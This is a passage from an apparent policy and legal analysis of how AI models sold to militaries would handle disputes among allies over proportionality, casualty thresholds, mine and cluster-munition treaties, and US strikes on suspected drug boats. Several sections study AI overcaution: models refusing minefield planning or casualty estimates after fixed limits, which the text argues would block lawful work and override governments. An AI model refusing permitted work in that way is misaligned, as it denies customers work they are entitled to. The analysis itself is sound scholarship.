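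American estimates could also be badly wrong. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

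The Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said it had not found them effective or useful. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that strong evidence linked lower values to less civilian harm, because they forced commanders to think about people they never saw. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a value of zero was stricter than the law required and gave the Islamic State time to commit more atrocities. Both may be right, since a stricter limit can protect people near a target but prolong a campaign. Neither man offered figures to show which effect was larger.

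### US policy since 2025

From 2022 the Pentagon tried to reduce civilian harm through better planning. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme placed specialists in regional commands, where they studied how civilians lived in combat zones and advised on strikes. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked 11 commands about cutting the programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that nine chose the mildest cut offered, which would have removed 65% of the staff but kept the programme running, and two asked to keep all of it. Central Command warned that cuts would make its forces more likely to misidentify targets.

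Hegseth cut the programme anyway. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security personnel said the administration had also lowered the level of authorization for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme. The following month, an international group on protecting civilians that the United States had co-founded met at NATO headquarters without an American delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

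Much of the policy survives on paper. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) still relies on the programme's 2023 instruction and asserts that US forces routinely follow standards "more protective of civilians than required by the law of war". It attributes 153 civilian deaths to US operations in 2025, all from three air strikes in Yemen. The deadliest, on the port of Ras Isa, killed 80 people. Central Command said at the time that it wanted to cut off the Houthi movement's fuel and revenue, so lawyers could dispute whether the port was a lawful target as well as whether the deaths were excessive.

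That total is probably too low. The units involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, and Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the count excludes everyone killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

After these changes, an American officer had the same legal duty of proportionality in 2026 as in 2024, but fewer specialists to help carry it out. A supplier that had trained a model to treat the 2023 policy as law would now be holding the Pentagon to standards that the department had chosen and could lawfully relax.

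### Why a threshold is not the legal test

A threshold compares expected civilian deaths with a fixed number, while the law compares them with the military advantage of the particular attack. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians falls below a limit of 20 whether the target is a brigade commander or a recruit guarding a gate, but killing the recruit may bring so little advantage that the strike would be unlawful. Conversely, a strike expected to kill two civilians exceeds a limit of zero but may well be lawful if it stops a missile launch.

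A limit also does not cover precautions. Officers who expect four deaths when their limit is 20 must still ask whether a smaller bomb or a later hour would spare them. In 2014 Israel telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile before it bombed the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and nobody died. In October 2023 it bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. According to his brother, the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his family. The 2014 strike suggests that precautions can matter more than the limit.

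Thresholds are still useful because they send the hardest decisions to people with more authority, and a low threshold makes staff estimate civilian deaths before they strike. They do harm when officers treat the number as permission. Gersten's history of the American thresholds shows how easily that happens. Central Command adopted them partly to end arguments with lawyers, whose job was to ask whether the particular strike was lawful.

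### What goes on each side of the scale

Governments also disagree about what to weigh. On joining Additional Protocol I, Britain, Germany and several other states declared, as Australia did, that they judge military advantage for an attack as a whole. This makes sense for a bombing raid on a decoy target, which gains little by itself but may draw the enemy away from a landing. But a planner could stretch "the attack" to cover the whole war, and victory would then outweigh almost any number of deaths. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol would limit this by requiring the advantage to be substantial and relatively close.

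New Zealand and the US manual, like Australia, count the security of the attacking forces as part of the military advantage. A commander who loses fewer soldiers can keep fighting, which is a military advantage in the ordinary sense. Critics reply that nearly every bombing is safer for the attacker than a ground assault, so an army that gives this much weight can justify bombing almost anywhere. They prefer to consider the danger to soldiers when deciding which precautions are feasible.

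Even close allies disagree about how to count human shields. The Protocol forbids a defender to use civilians as shields, but under Article 51(8) a breach does not release the attacker from its duties towards those civilians. The ICRC therefore counts people who are forced to act as shields like any other civilians. The British manual counts them too, but allows the enemy's unlawful conduct to weigh in the attacker's favour. The first edition of the US manual, in 2015, left harm to human shields out of the proportionality calculation, and a revision in December 2016 put it back for people who had not volunteered. Israel says that Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians affects how Israel can apply the rules. Much of this dispute concerns people who simply live near a fighter, such as a family asleep in its own flat, and who have not volunteered as shields.

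It can be unclear which later deaths count as harm from a strike. The American and Danish manuals both cover hospital patients who die soon after a strike on a power station. If the strike also stops water pumps and someone dies of an infection three weeks later, it is less clear that the American wording covers the death. The Danish test of foreseeable harm could cover it if planners knew what the power station supplied.

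### Twelve expected deaths in an apartment block

Suppose an enemy commander who leads 100 fighters and directs rocket fire is sleeping in an apartment block with 40 registered residents. Phone data suggest that 60% of the district's population has left, so planners expect 16 civilians inside. An engineering model predicts that the planned bomb would kill three-quarters of them, or 12 civilians.

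| Threshold | What happens at 12 expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Israel before October 2023: often zero, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Over the limit except in rare cases |
| Israel, 7 October 2023: 20 | A mid-ranking officer may approve |
| Israel, 5 November 2023: 10 for low-ranking fighters who pose no imminent threat | Needs special permission only if the commander falls in that group |
| United States, Iraq 2003: 30 | Within the limit |
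| United States, most Islamic State targets: zero | Goes to a higher commander |
| United States since 2018: no number in doctrine | The responsible commander judges |

Nothing about the building changes from row to row, and neither does the law.

The estimate of 12 deaths can change with how a state reads the rule. Suppose enemy fighters have forced five of the 12 to stay. The ICRC and Britain would still count 12, though a British adviser could give weight to the enemy's conduct. Under the 2015 American manual, the count would have been seven. Suppose instead that nobody has been forced to stay, but the bomb would also destroy a substation in the basement, cutting power to a nearby clinic where three patients would die within hours. Both the American and the Danish wording would then give a count of 15. If planners could also foresee four deaths from dirty water over the next month, the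 Danish test could raise the count to 19.

Planners have no comparable way to calculate the military advantage. They may expect the commander's death to halt rocket fire for a week, or only for a day if a capable deputy takes over. If the strike is one of six that together would open a road, British and German advisers may consider the value of the road. They should then also count the deaths from all six strikes, because comparing the gain from the whole operation with the harm from one bomb would be misleading. A ground raid might kill only two civilians, but five of the attacking soldiers might die. An Australian adviser could count the soldiers' safety as part of the advantage of bombing, while others would ask only whether the raid was feasible.

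A model could do much of the calculation. It could estimate who is at home, predict the blast from each available bomb, trace which clinics depend on the substation and recalculate the toll under each government's reading. It could also show how much the estimate of 12 deaths depends on the number of people inside. If displaced families have moved in and 60 people are there, the same bomb would kill 45. Even a correct average can mislead, since an average of 12 could mean an equal chance of no deaths or 24. A limit of 20 would allow that strike if the army applied it to the average, but not if it applied it to the plausible worst case.

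The final step is a value judgement, because nobody can measure how many neighbours' lives a week without rockets is worth. Reasonable commanders could disagree about whether 12 deaths would be excessive in this case, but they would find it much harder to defend 12 deaths in a strike on the recruit at the gate.

### Software that estimates proportionality

The best argument for using software is that unaided people have done this badly. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures. The United States already has programs that estimate collateral damage. A newer one could compare more weapons and attack times than a tired staff officer, or detect a clinic that staff had missed. It could also record each assumption for investigators. An Israeli officer who used Lavender said he trusted a statistical mechanism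 more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

That trust needs evidence that the predictions are right, and armies have collected little of it. Garlasco said the Pentagon had not compared expected with actual deaths in more than 20 years. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to isolate how well a particular tool reduced casualties. Larry Lewis, who worked on a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed. He said such figures were practical and needed, because predicted and actual harm differed. Israel also rarely tried to count the civilian dead when it reviewed its strikes. Turse reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre scrapped a database of civilian harm records while it was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Engineers would need such records to check a model's estimates.

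Speed tempts officers to accept unchecked output and lets an army attack many more targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who argue that systems such as Lavender, as reporters have described them, serve to expand the list of targets rather than refine it. Even accurate estimates for individual strikes could contribute to more civilian deaths overall if they allow an army to approve ten times as many strikes.

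These objections are stronger against a program that declares a strike proportionate than against one that estimates deaths. Engineers can compare an estimate with the actual death toll if somebody counts the dead. They have no agreed right answers for testing a judgement of proportionality, and a model trained on one army's past approvals would reproduce that army's habits. American, Israeli and European forces all leave this judgement to a commander, so a program that refused to make it would suit them. They must also assess the expected harm before they attack, so a program that refused to estimate it would not suit any of them.

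If a supplier trained the model to stop helping once its estimate passed 20 civilian deaths, the supplier would impose one army's policy on all the others, and staff who wanted the strike could get round the limit by entering fewer residents. But if the model gives an estimate without judging whether the deaths would be excessive, a customer can add one line of code that compares its estimate of 12 with a limit of 20 and approves the strike automatically.

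## Landmines and cluster munitions: allies bound by different treaties

Whether a state may lay anti-personnel mines depends on which treaties it has joined and on the date. Lawyers can look this up, whereas they may never agree on whether 12 deaths are excessive. The Ottawa Convention, for example, forbade the Finnish army to lay such mines until 10 January 2026, when Finland's withdrawal took effect. Few legal differences between allies are as easy to write down, so this one should be among the easiest to build into a model.

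### What the treaties ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bars its parties from ever using, developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, defines these in its guide *Understanding Landmines* as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and the treaty allows no reservations, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, at least 84% of them civilians, according to a count that Global Rift cites.

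Whether the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits a mine depends on what sets it off. The treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, and Australia declared on ratifying it that it does not cover munitions detonated by command either. On Australia's reading, a sentry may watch a path and set off a charge by hand, but may not leave a tripwire to set it off. Replacing the tripwire with a camera and recognition software would probably not make the charge lawful, because a person's presence would still set it off.

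The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions similarly bans weapons that typically open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Many bomblets fail to explode and stay on the ground, where they endanger civilians much as mines do. The United States opposes the ban partly because it believes these weapons sometimes put fewer civilians at risk. The US manual, quoted by Articles of War, gives the example of a military target such as a dam, where bomblets may be less likely than other bombs to release the water.

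American officials do not always keep to that position. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran's cluster munitions as "inherently indiscriminate". Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) notes that this contradicts US policy. A model that learned American law from officials' speeches could pick up the wrong rule.

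Both treaties also forbid their parties to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaties ban, in the words of the United Nations text of the cluster convention. A party must therefore avoid helping an ally with banned acts, even if that ally never joined, and much of the legal difficulty in coalitions comes from the word "assist".

### Which allies have joined, and which have left

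Five of the NATO members that border Russia left the Ottawa Convention after giving the required six months' notice. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. The United Nations' official register (*Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*) and the Dutch government's Verdragenbank give the same dates for all five withdrawals.

| NATO member | Ottawa Convention (mines) | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
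|---|---|---|
| Britain, Canada, Germany and 20 others | Party | Party |
| Greece, Romania and Turkey | Party | Never joined |
| Lithuania | Left on 27 December 2025 | Left on 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia and Latvia | Left on 27 December 2025 | Never joined |
| Finland | Left on 10 January 2026 | Never joined |
| Poland | Left on 20 February 2026 | Never joined |
| United States | Never joined | Never joined |

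The Ottawa Convention still binds 26 of NATO's 32 members. USCBL-USCMC, an American campaign against both weapons, counts 23 NATO members that have signed or joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A supplier could not sort these customers into an American group and a European one. Turkey, for instance, has stayed outside Additional Protocol I, like the United States, but is bound by the Ottawa Convention, like Britain and Germany.

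Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the cluster convention in July 2024 because it thought the weapons would be useful against a Russian invasion. Finland gave a similar reason for leaving the mine treaty. Its Ministry for Foreign Affairs cited the country's defence needs in the notice *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, and said that Finland remains committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims. Finland, Lithuania and Poland all plan to make new mines, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

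Ukraine's obligations under the Ottawa Convention are disputed. Ukraine told the UN that it had suspended the convention from 17 July 2025. The other parties replied that December that the treaty does not allow suspension. Abramson notes that a state at war cannot withdraw either. A supplier with a Ukrainian customer would have to choose between Ukraine's view of its obligations and the other parties' view.

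### What US forces may do with mines

Until the end of 2025, the United States was closer to its allies in its policy on mines than in its treaty commitments. In 2014 it adopted a policy of not using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The first Trump administration dropped the policy, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022 but agreed in late 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

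On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cancelled the Biden rules in a memo from the Department of War (2025). The interim policy attached to it sets no express geographic limits on US use of mines. The heads of combatant commands, such as Central Command, may authorise them in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails. US forces must also take precautions for civilians, record where the mines are and deal with them once the fighting stops. Those duties come from the Amended Mines Protocol of 1996, a less demanding treaty that the United States and most of its partners have joined.

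Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim policy applies until he signs the permanent one. In April 2026, Human Rights Watch was still asking what the current policy was (*Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*, 2026).

The memo argues that mines let US forces use fewer troops to slow a larger enemy and steer it into areas where they can concentrate their fire. It also argues that mines which reliably expire pose no long-term danger. If the expiry mechanism works, this answers the complaint about mines that kill decades later, but not the complaint that a live mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. The Ottawa Convention bans short-lived mines as well.

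In March 2026, photographs from a residential area near Shiraz, Iran, showed American anti-tank mines scattered by aircraft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this appeared to be the first American use of landmines in more than two decades. The Ottawa Convention does not cover anti-tank mines, so it would not by itself have stopped a British officer from helping to plan the drop. But the Gator system that scatters them can also carry anti-personnel mines, and Human Rights Watch asked whether US forces had dropped those too. Planning software would need data on the dispenser's contents to determine which allies might take part.

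### How allies with different duties fight together

Military lawyers use the term legal interoperability for the ways allies with different legal duties manage to fight together. The simplest way is to divide the work. American engineers, for example, might lay mines while British troops hold a bridge elsewhere. The United States does not ask its allies to break their treaties. When the Department of Defense loosened its mine policy in 2020, it said it would expect other countries to abide by their legal obligations.

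Dividing the work is harder when one army depends on another's weapons. A Canadian soldier under fire may radio for air support and get an American jet carrying cluster bombs. The United States did not join the negotiations on the cluster convention, but leaked cables described in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* show that it lobbied other governments over such joint operations.

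Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows parties to fight alongside states that might use these weapons. But it forbids a party to "expressly request" their use when the choice of munition is within that party's exclusive control, since this would let it avoid its own ban by having an ally carry out the strike.

In Canadian parliamentary hearings recorded on openparliament.ca, a witness defending the government's position said negotiators had worried that soldiers who simply called for fire could be accused of requesting cluster munitions. A critic of the bill agreed that such soldiers should not be punished, as long as they had no effective control over the tactical decisions that followed, but thought Canada's exceptions were much broader than other states had needed. The act published by Justice Canada kept exceptions to its bans. The bans apply to "any person", so they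 can cover a civilian contractor as well as a soldier.

The Ottawa Convention has no equivalent of Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which allows joint operations with states outside the treaty, so several parties made their own declarations about such operations. Britain declared that "mere participation in the planning or execution" of operations with states outside the Ottawa Convention is not, by itself, assistance. Canada's declaration is similar but does not mention planning. Australia interprets "assist" as "actual and direct physical participation" in a banned activity, which would allow it to guard an ally's troops while they lay mines. Germany made no declaration. Since the convention allows no reservations, these declarations can only explain how a state interprets its duties, and other parties may interpret those duties differently.

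States can also restrict their own troops through national caveats, which stop NATO commanders from using a country's forces fully in line with the operation plan. A caveat can be in place before the mission starts, whereas a country uses the red card when a particular task comes up.

Caveats are classified, so few examples are public. *International humanitarian law interoperability in multinational operations* cites a case, reported by Der Spiegel in 2008, in which German special forces in Afghanistan let a Taliban commander escape because they had no authority to kill him. The restriction was a military disadvantage, but it applied only to the Germans, and other coalition troops could still pursue the man under their own rules.

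### Whether drafting a minefield plan is assistance

Britain leads NATO's multinational force in Estonia, Canada leads the one in Latvia, and Germany leads the one in Lithuania. Since December 2025 the host armies have been allowed to lay anti-personnel mines, but the visiting armies are still banned from doing so. If a host army asks a joint staff to plan a minefield, the visiting officers have to work out how much of the planning they are allowed to do.

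The British officer's declaration mentions planning, so it probably covers planning artillery fire for an operation in which Estonians lay mines. Choosing where each mine goes is harder to describe as "mere participation". The Canadian officer's declaration does not mention planning, so it protects the officer less. The German government may agree with the British reading but has not registered it, so its officer has no declaration to cite. An Australian officer on the same staff could argue that drawing a map is not physical participation. Without any declaration, the ordinary meaning of "assist" would seem to include making a detailed plan for laying the mines.

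*Closer to home*, an article on partnered operations, sets out the general rule on aiding another state's unlawful act. The rule adds little here, because an ally that helps Estonia lay a minefield Estonia may lawfully lay is not aiding an unlawful act by Estonia.

If a model drafts the plan, the legal duty still belongs to people and states. When an Estonian officer types the request into software that Estonia runs, Britain has not obviously assisted anyone. Germany's position is less clear if its staff maintain the system for the whole headquarters. In a similar Dutch debate about cluster munitions, some members of parliament understood the ban on assistance to cover letting the weapons pass through the country. If transit counts as assistance, running the computer that designs the minefield might count too. The British, Canadian and Australian declarations date from 1997 to 1999 and do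 not mention software.

The design of the software can also affect who has requested a weapon, even if the model is identical. If a Canadian controller enters only a target and an American officer picks the bomb, Article 21 protects the Canadian. If the screen lists the available American bombs and automatically orders whichever one the controller selects, the Canadian looks much more like the person controlling the choice.

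### Refusals and the red card

A model trained to refuse to plan minefields would have suited the Finnish army until 9 January 2026, at least for mines it meant to lay immediately. The refusal might have been too strict even then, because the convention does not list planning as a banned activity, and Finnish staff could argue that they were free to prepare in December for mines they would lay in February. After 10 January, the refusal would have blocked lawful work until the supplier retrained the model. Between 2 December 2025 and 20 February 2026, six NATO members changed their legal duties or their policy on mines. A table of dates in the customer's settings could have reflected these changes, but it would not have settled what counts as assistance.

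A model that declined every request about placing mines could also endanger civilians. The Amended Mines Protocol requires armies to record their minefields and, where circumstances permit, to warn civilians. Such a model might decline to help with those records, or to help a clearance team work out where an enemy had probably laid mines.

Unlike a red card, the refusal would stop the Estonians as well as the British, although no government had objected. If the model answered vaguely instead of openly declining, a commander might not realise that a limit was involved. A closer equivalent to a red card would be a block on one country's accounts, which an officer from that country could apply and lift.

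That officer would still need to know what each task was for, and software can make this harder to see. NATO members already share targeting software. A planning program could divide the work of planning a minefield into small tasks, such as finding the roads tanks are likely to use, checking how soft the ground is and calculating how many trucks the engineers need. A German officer might complete two of these without learning that they were for mines. In an ordinary headquarters, the officer could ask the colleague who sent the request, but a program that passes on only the calculation gives the officer no reason to ask.

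## US strikes on suspected drug boats: allies who dispute that the law of war applies

On 2 September 2025 US forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs, and later extended the strikes to the eastern Pacific. The Trump administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. UN officials and several friendly governments say the strikes are unlawful killings. Governments disagree here about whether the law of armed conflict applies at all, whereas in the disputes over oil trucks, casualty estimates and mines they disagree about what it requires.

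### The campaign so far

According to the federal judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), President Trump authorised military force on 25 July 2025 against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug vessels, reportedly without requiring forces to positively identify anyone on board.

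Before then, the US Coast Guard stopped such boats, detained the crews and seized the drugs, and it still does. Its seizures in 2025 were running at a record pace, according to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report published for the American Society of International Law.

The latest strike, on 5 December 2026, killed two people. The Associated Press put the total at 248 or more deaths (in Jamaica Gleaner, *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean*, 2026). The news outlet The Hill counts at least 74 strikes and 250 deaths (cited in Inquisitr, *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean*, 2026). Strikes have become less frequent. They stopped for more than two months before resuming in August (PBS NewsHour, *U.S. strikes a vessel in the eastern Pacific, killing 2 people*, 2026), and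 the December strike was only the second since late October.

Southern Command, which runs the operation, said that "confirmed intelligence" showed the boat was involved in trafficking, but gave no evidence that it carried drugs. The administration has also published little about who the dead were. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived one attack and relatives of two Trinidadians who died in another are suing the administration.

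### The American case

In notices to Congress, the administration said that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels, which it did not name. This is the legal term for a war between a state and an organised armed group. The administration called the crews "unlawful combatants" and described drug trafficking as an armed attack that entitles the United States to defend itself.

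The full reasoning is in a secret memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Engelmayer dates the memo to 5 September 2025, three days after the first strikes. According to the New York Times, as quoted in Taegan Goddard's *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump’s Claims* (2025), the memo's premise that a war exists relies heavily on the White House's own assertions.

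The Intercept (2025), citing two unnamed officials, reported that the memo treats the drugs as lawful military targets because they earn money for the cartels. This is the war-sustaining argument that the United States used to justify striking the Islamic State's oil. The *Law of War Manual* also cites a precedent involving drugs, in which coalition forces in Afghanistan destroyed narcotics to weaken the Taliban's finances. If there were a war with the cartels, an American lawyer could make a serious case for sinking the cargo, though most other governments would reject it.

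Targeting the crew is harder to justify. A separate, public memo from the same office, on the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, states that civilians who assist "in war-sustaining activities" are participating directly in hostilities, and so may be killed. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* objects that the memo cites no authority for this and that the Pentagon had never publicly taken such a position. The Pentagon's manual does not count even workers in an arms factory far from the fighting as direct participants, and a man moving cocaine has less connection to combat than they do.

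American practice in 2015 was consistent with the manual. US forces counted the Islamic State's oil trucks as military objectives, but Just Security points out that they treated the drivers as protected civilians and warned them before the attack.

The administration has also told Congress that the strikes are not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, a US statute that limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval. This is awkward to reconcile with its claim to be at war, but the two positions do not formally contradict each other because "hostilities" has its own meaning in the statute.

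### Why critics say there is no war

A non-international armed conflict requires intense, protracted violence between a state and a group organised enough to fight. The Pentagon's manual recognises both criteria. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (November 2025) argues that the boat campaign meets neither. Its argument is that smuggling drugs is not armed violence, however many people the drugs later kill, and that Tren de Aragua, one of the designated groups, does not appear to have organised armed forces. In April 2025, US intelligence analysts described the group as decentralised and made up of loosely organised cells.

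The American delegate told the UN Security Council that the cartels are well organised and have "extensive paramilitary capabilities". That may be true of some cartels, since groups in Mexico and Colombia have fought their own governments intensely enough to count as parties to a war. But it may not be true of others, and outsiders can't test the claim while the administration declines to say which groups it is fighting.

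The Just Security article concedes that repeated American attacks could arguably reach the intensity required for an armed conflict, even though the violence comes from one side. It was written after about 20 strikes, and there have now been more than three times as many. It would be odd if a government could make its killings lawful by carrying out enough of them. However, some scholars require both sides to exchange fire, and the organisation requirement would still apply.

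Without an armed conflict, human rights law governs the strikes and bans arbitrary killing. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called drug trafficking a matter for law enforcement, in which officers may kill intentionally only as a last resort against someone who poses an imminent threat to life. A claim of self-defence does not remove that limit. The United States maintains that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main human rights treaty on this point, does not bind it outside its territory. Most authorities disagree, and Just Security adds that the ban is also customary law, which applies abroad even if the treaty does not.

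American practice makes it difficult to present the killings as a last resort. By September 2026 US forces had attacked five alleged refuelling boats, and according to Madison365 they removed the crews before sinking the boats. The Coast Guard also regularly stops speedboats, though these are harder to stop than refuelling boats. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that interdiction "doesn't work" as a deterrent. Even if he is right, human rights law does not allow a state to kill suspects because arrests have failed to deter others.

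France's foreign minister has said that the operations violate international law, and the European Union's foreign policy chief has said that they have no legal justification. China told the Security Council that such operations infringe the right to life. On this issue, France's position is closer to China's than to that of the United States. The Pentagon has replied that it acts "in accordance with the law of armed conflict", but whether that law applies is the point in dispute.

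### What allies held back

Britain has intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories and for years helped the United States find drug boats. According to a CNN report carried by the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, the information usually went to a joint task force in Florida so that the Coast Guard could stop the boats and arrest the crews. Once the strikes began, British officials worried that the same information would help select targets.

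In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence with the US on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. Bertrand's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (2025) reports that Britain considers the attacks illegal and does not want to be complicit. Rubio called the story false but did not say what was wrong with it, so his denial is not much evidence against it. The British prime minister's office did not deny it, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*. That is only modest support for a report that rests on unnamed sources, because governments often decline to discuss intelligence.

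Canada told the United States not to use Canadian information for the strikes, but continued to work with the US Coast Guard. Reports said that the Netherlands had also cut back on sharing information, partly over human rights and partly for fear of helping Russia, so its decision can't be attributed to the strikes alone. Colombia suspended intelligence sharing with US agencies until the strikes end. Mexico announced an arrangement for its navy to intercept boats near its coast, which would give the United States less reason to attack them.

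These were the positions in November 2025. The United States has carried out more than 50 strikes since then, so the limits did not stop the campaign. They may still have kept the allies out of it, as the law on assistance requires.

### Article 16 and the problem of knowing

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rule on complicity in Article 16 of its Articles on State Responsibility. A state that helps another commit an internationally wrongful act is responsible for its own contribution if it knows the circumstances and the same obligation binds both states. The International Court of Justice has held that this rule is customary law.

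Because of the second condition, the rule matters more here than in the Baltic minefields. The ban on arbitrary killing binds both Britain and the United States, whereas the Baltic host countries have left the treaty that binds the visiting forces. Britain also cannot rely on the American view that the strikes are lawful, because whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts, not on what one government declares.

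Knowledge is the more contested condition. A British analyst who passed on a boat's position in August 2025 could expect the Coast Guard to arrest the crew. By November the United States had announced about 20 strikes and promised more, and Just Security argues that no government sharing information on such boats could then claim ignorance. A government might answer that it could not know which boats would be attacked, because the Coast Guard was still making arrests. That answer has some force if Article 16 requires near certainty about how the particular information will be used. It is weaker under human rights law, where knowingly taking the risk may be enough, though this is unsettled.

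Britain's reported approach of withholding information is safer than Canada's approach of setting a condition on its use, because a condition works only if the recipient respects it. Just Security doubts that diplomatic assurances would reduce the legal risk by much. But without the information, the Coast Guard probably makes fewer arrests.

Shared software would make either approach harder to maintain. Suppose Britain and the United States search their reports through the same model. An American analyst asks which boats left a bay last night, and the model combines a British sighting with American radar data. Unless the system records where each fact came from and how its owner allows it to be used, the analyst receives the British information even though no one in London decided to share it.

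### What a model could work out about one boat

A US officer might ask a model where a speedboat carrying four people and a ton of cocaine will be in two hours. The calculation is the same whether a Coast Guard cutter or an armed drone will be waiting there, and the radar data doesn't show which. A model that refused such requests would hinder arrests and searches for boats in distress as well as strikes.

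Suppose the officer asks a model that has learned the law of armed conflict perfectly whether a strike would be lawful. It would report that the cocaine is a military objective only on the American reading, and that the four people are probably civilians under the Pentagon's manual. It might then weigh their deaths against the value of destroying the cargo. Another Just Security analysis concludes that neither the drugs nor the crew would be lawful targets even in a war, so a good model might advise against the strike. But it would have weighed four deaths against a military gain, which is not part of the test under human rights law. The model should have checked whether the four were about to kill anyone and whether somebody could arrest them.

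A supplier could train the model to check first whether there is an armed conflict. The model could state the test correctly and still be unable to apply it, because the government holds whatever evidence exists about which group the crew belongs to, how that group is organised and how much fighting it has done. Pentagon officials reportedly told Congress that a target needed only some connection to a designated group, even one "three hops away from a known member". Software is very good at finding such connections. If everyone had 50 contacts and none overlapped, about 120,000 people would be three steps from a single member, and a list of them would be almost no help in judging whether the group can fight a war.

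The US military, as the customer, would probably tell the model whether the strikes are part of a war. An executive order of February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on executive branch employees, so a military lawyer configuring the model could hardly enter that there is no war. If the model accepts the entry, it relies on a premise that other governments dispute, but if it rejects the entry, a company's software is overruling a government based on press reports and other training data.

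An AI supplier that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would be accepting a legal interpretation of the boat strikes that it had never seen. Judge Engelmayer ruled in September 2026 that the administration had adopted its memo on the strikes as its "working law", but the memo remained secret, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, was still fighting for its release in November.

An AI model could refuse some requests whether or not the law of war applies. Both the law of war and peacetime law forbid killing shipwrecked people who are no longer fighting. The Hill reported that one of the strikes in September 2025 killed survivors. Some Democrats called that a war crime, while Senator Roger Wicker, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he had seen no evidence of one. A model could decline to help attack people in the water without deciding whether the United States is at war,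 but it would have to be told that they are in the water.

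## How states check new weapons, and how they would check a language model

A government is supposed to find gaps like this before its forces use a system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party, in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon ...", to "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that applies to that party. Each state conducts its own review. Some governments proposed an international body to assess new weapons during the drafting of the Protocol, but the idea found little support (Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, Lieber Institute, 2025).

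Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not its possible misuse. Few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, so reviewers often attach conditions to a weapon's use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer might approve only for use against vehicles and structures with nobody in them. Because each state applies the law that binds it, two states can review the same weapon in good faith and reach different answers.

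### Whether the duty binds every state

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, so Article 36 binds them only if it is also customary law. Supporters of that view cite the more than 170 states that have joined, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which contained a duty to review new weapons. Buchan sees two problems with this argument. First, a 2019 article put the number of countries known to carry out reviews at fewer than 20, so most parties probably neglect the duty. Second, the argument gets little support from the conduct of states outside the treaty, which matters a great deal because no treaty compels it. Buchan knows of only two such states that review their weapons, Israel and the United States, and neither has accepted that the law requires it. The United States has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law".

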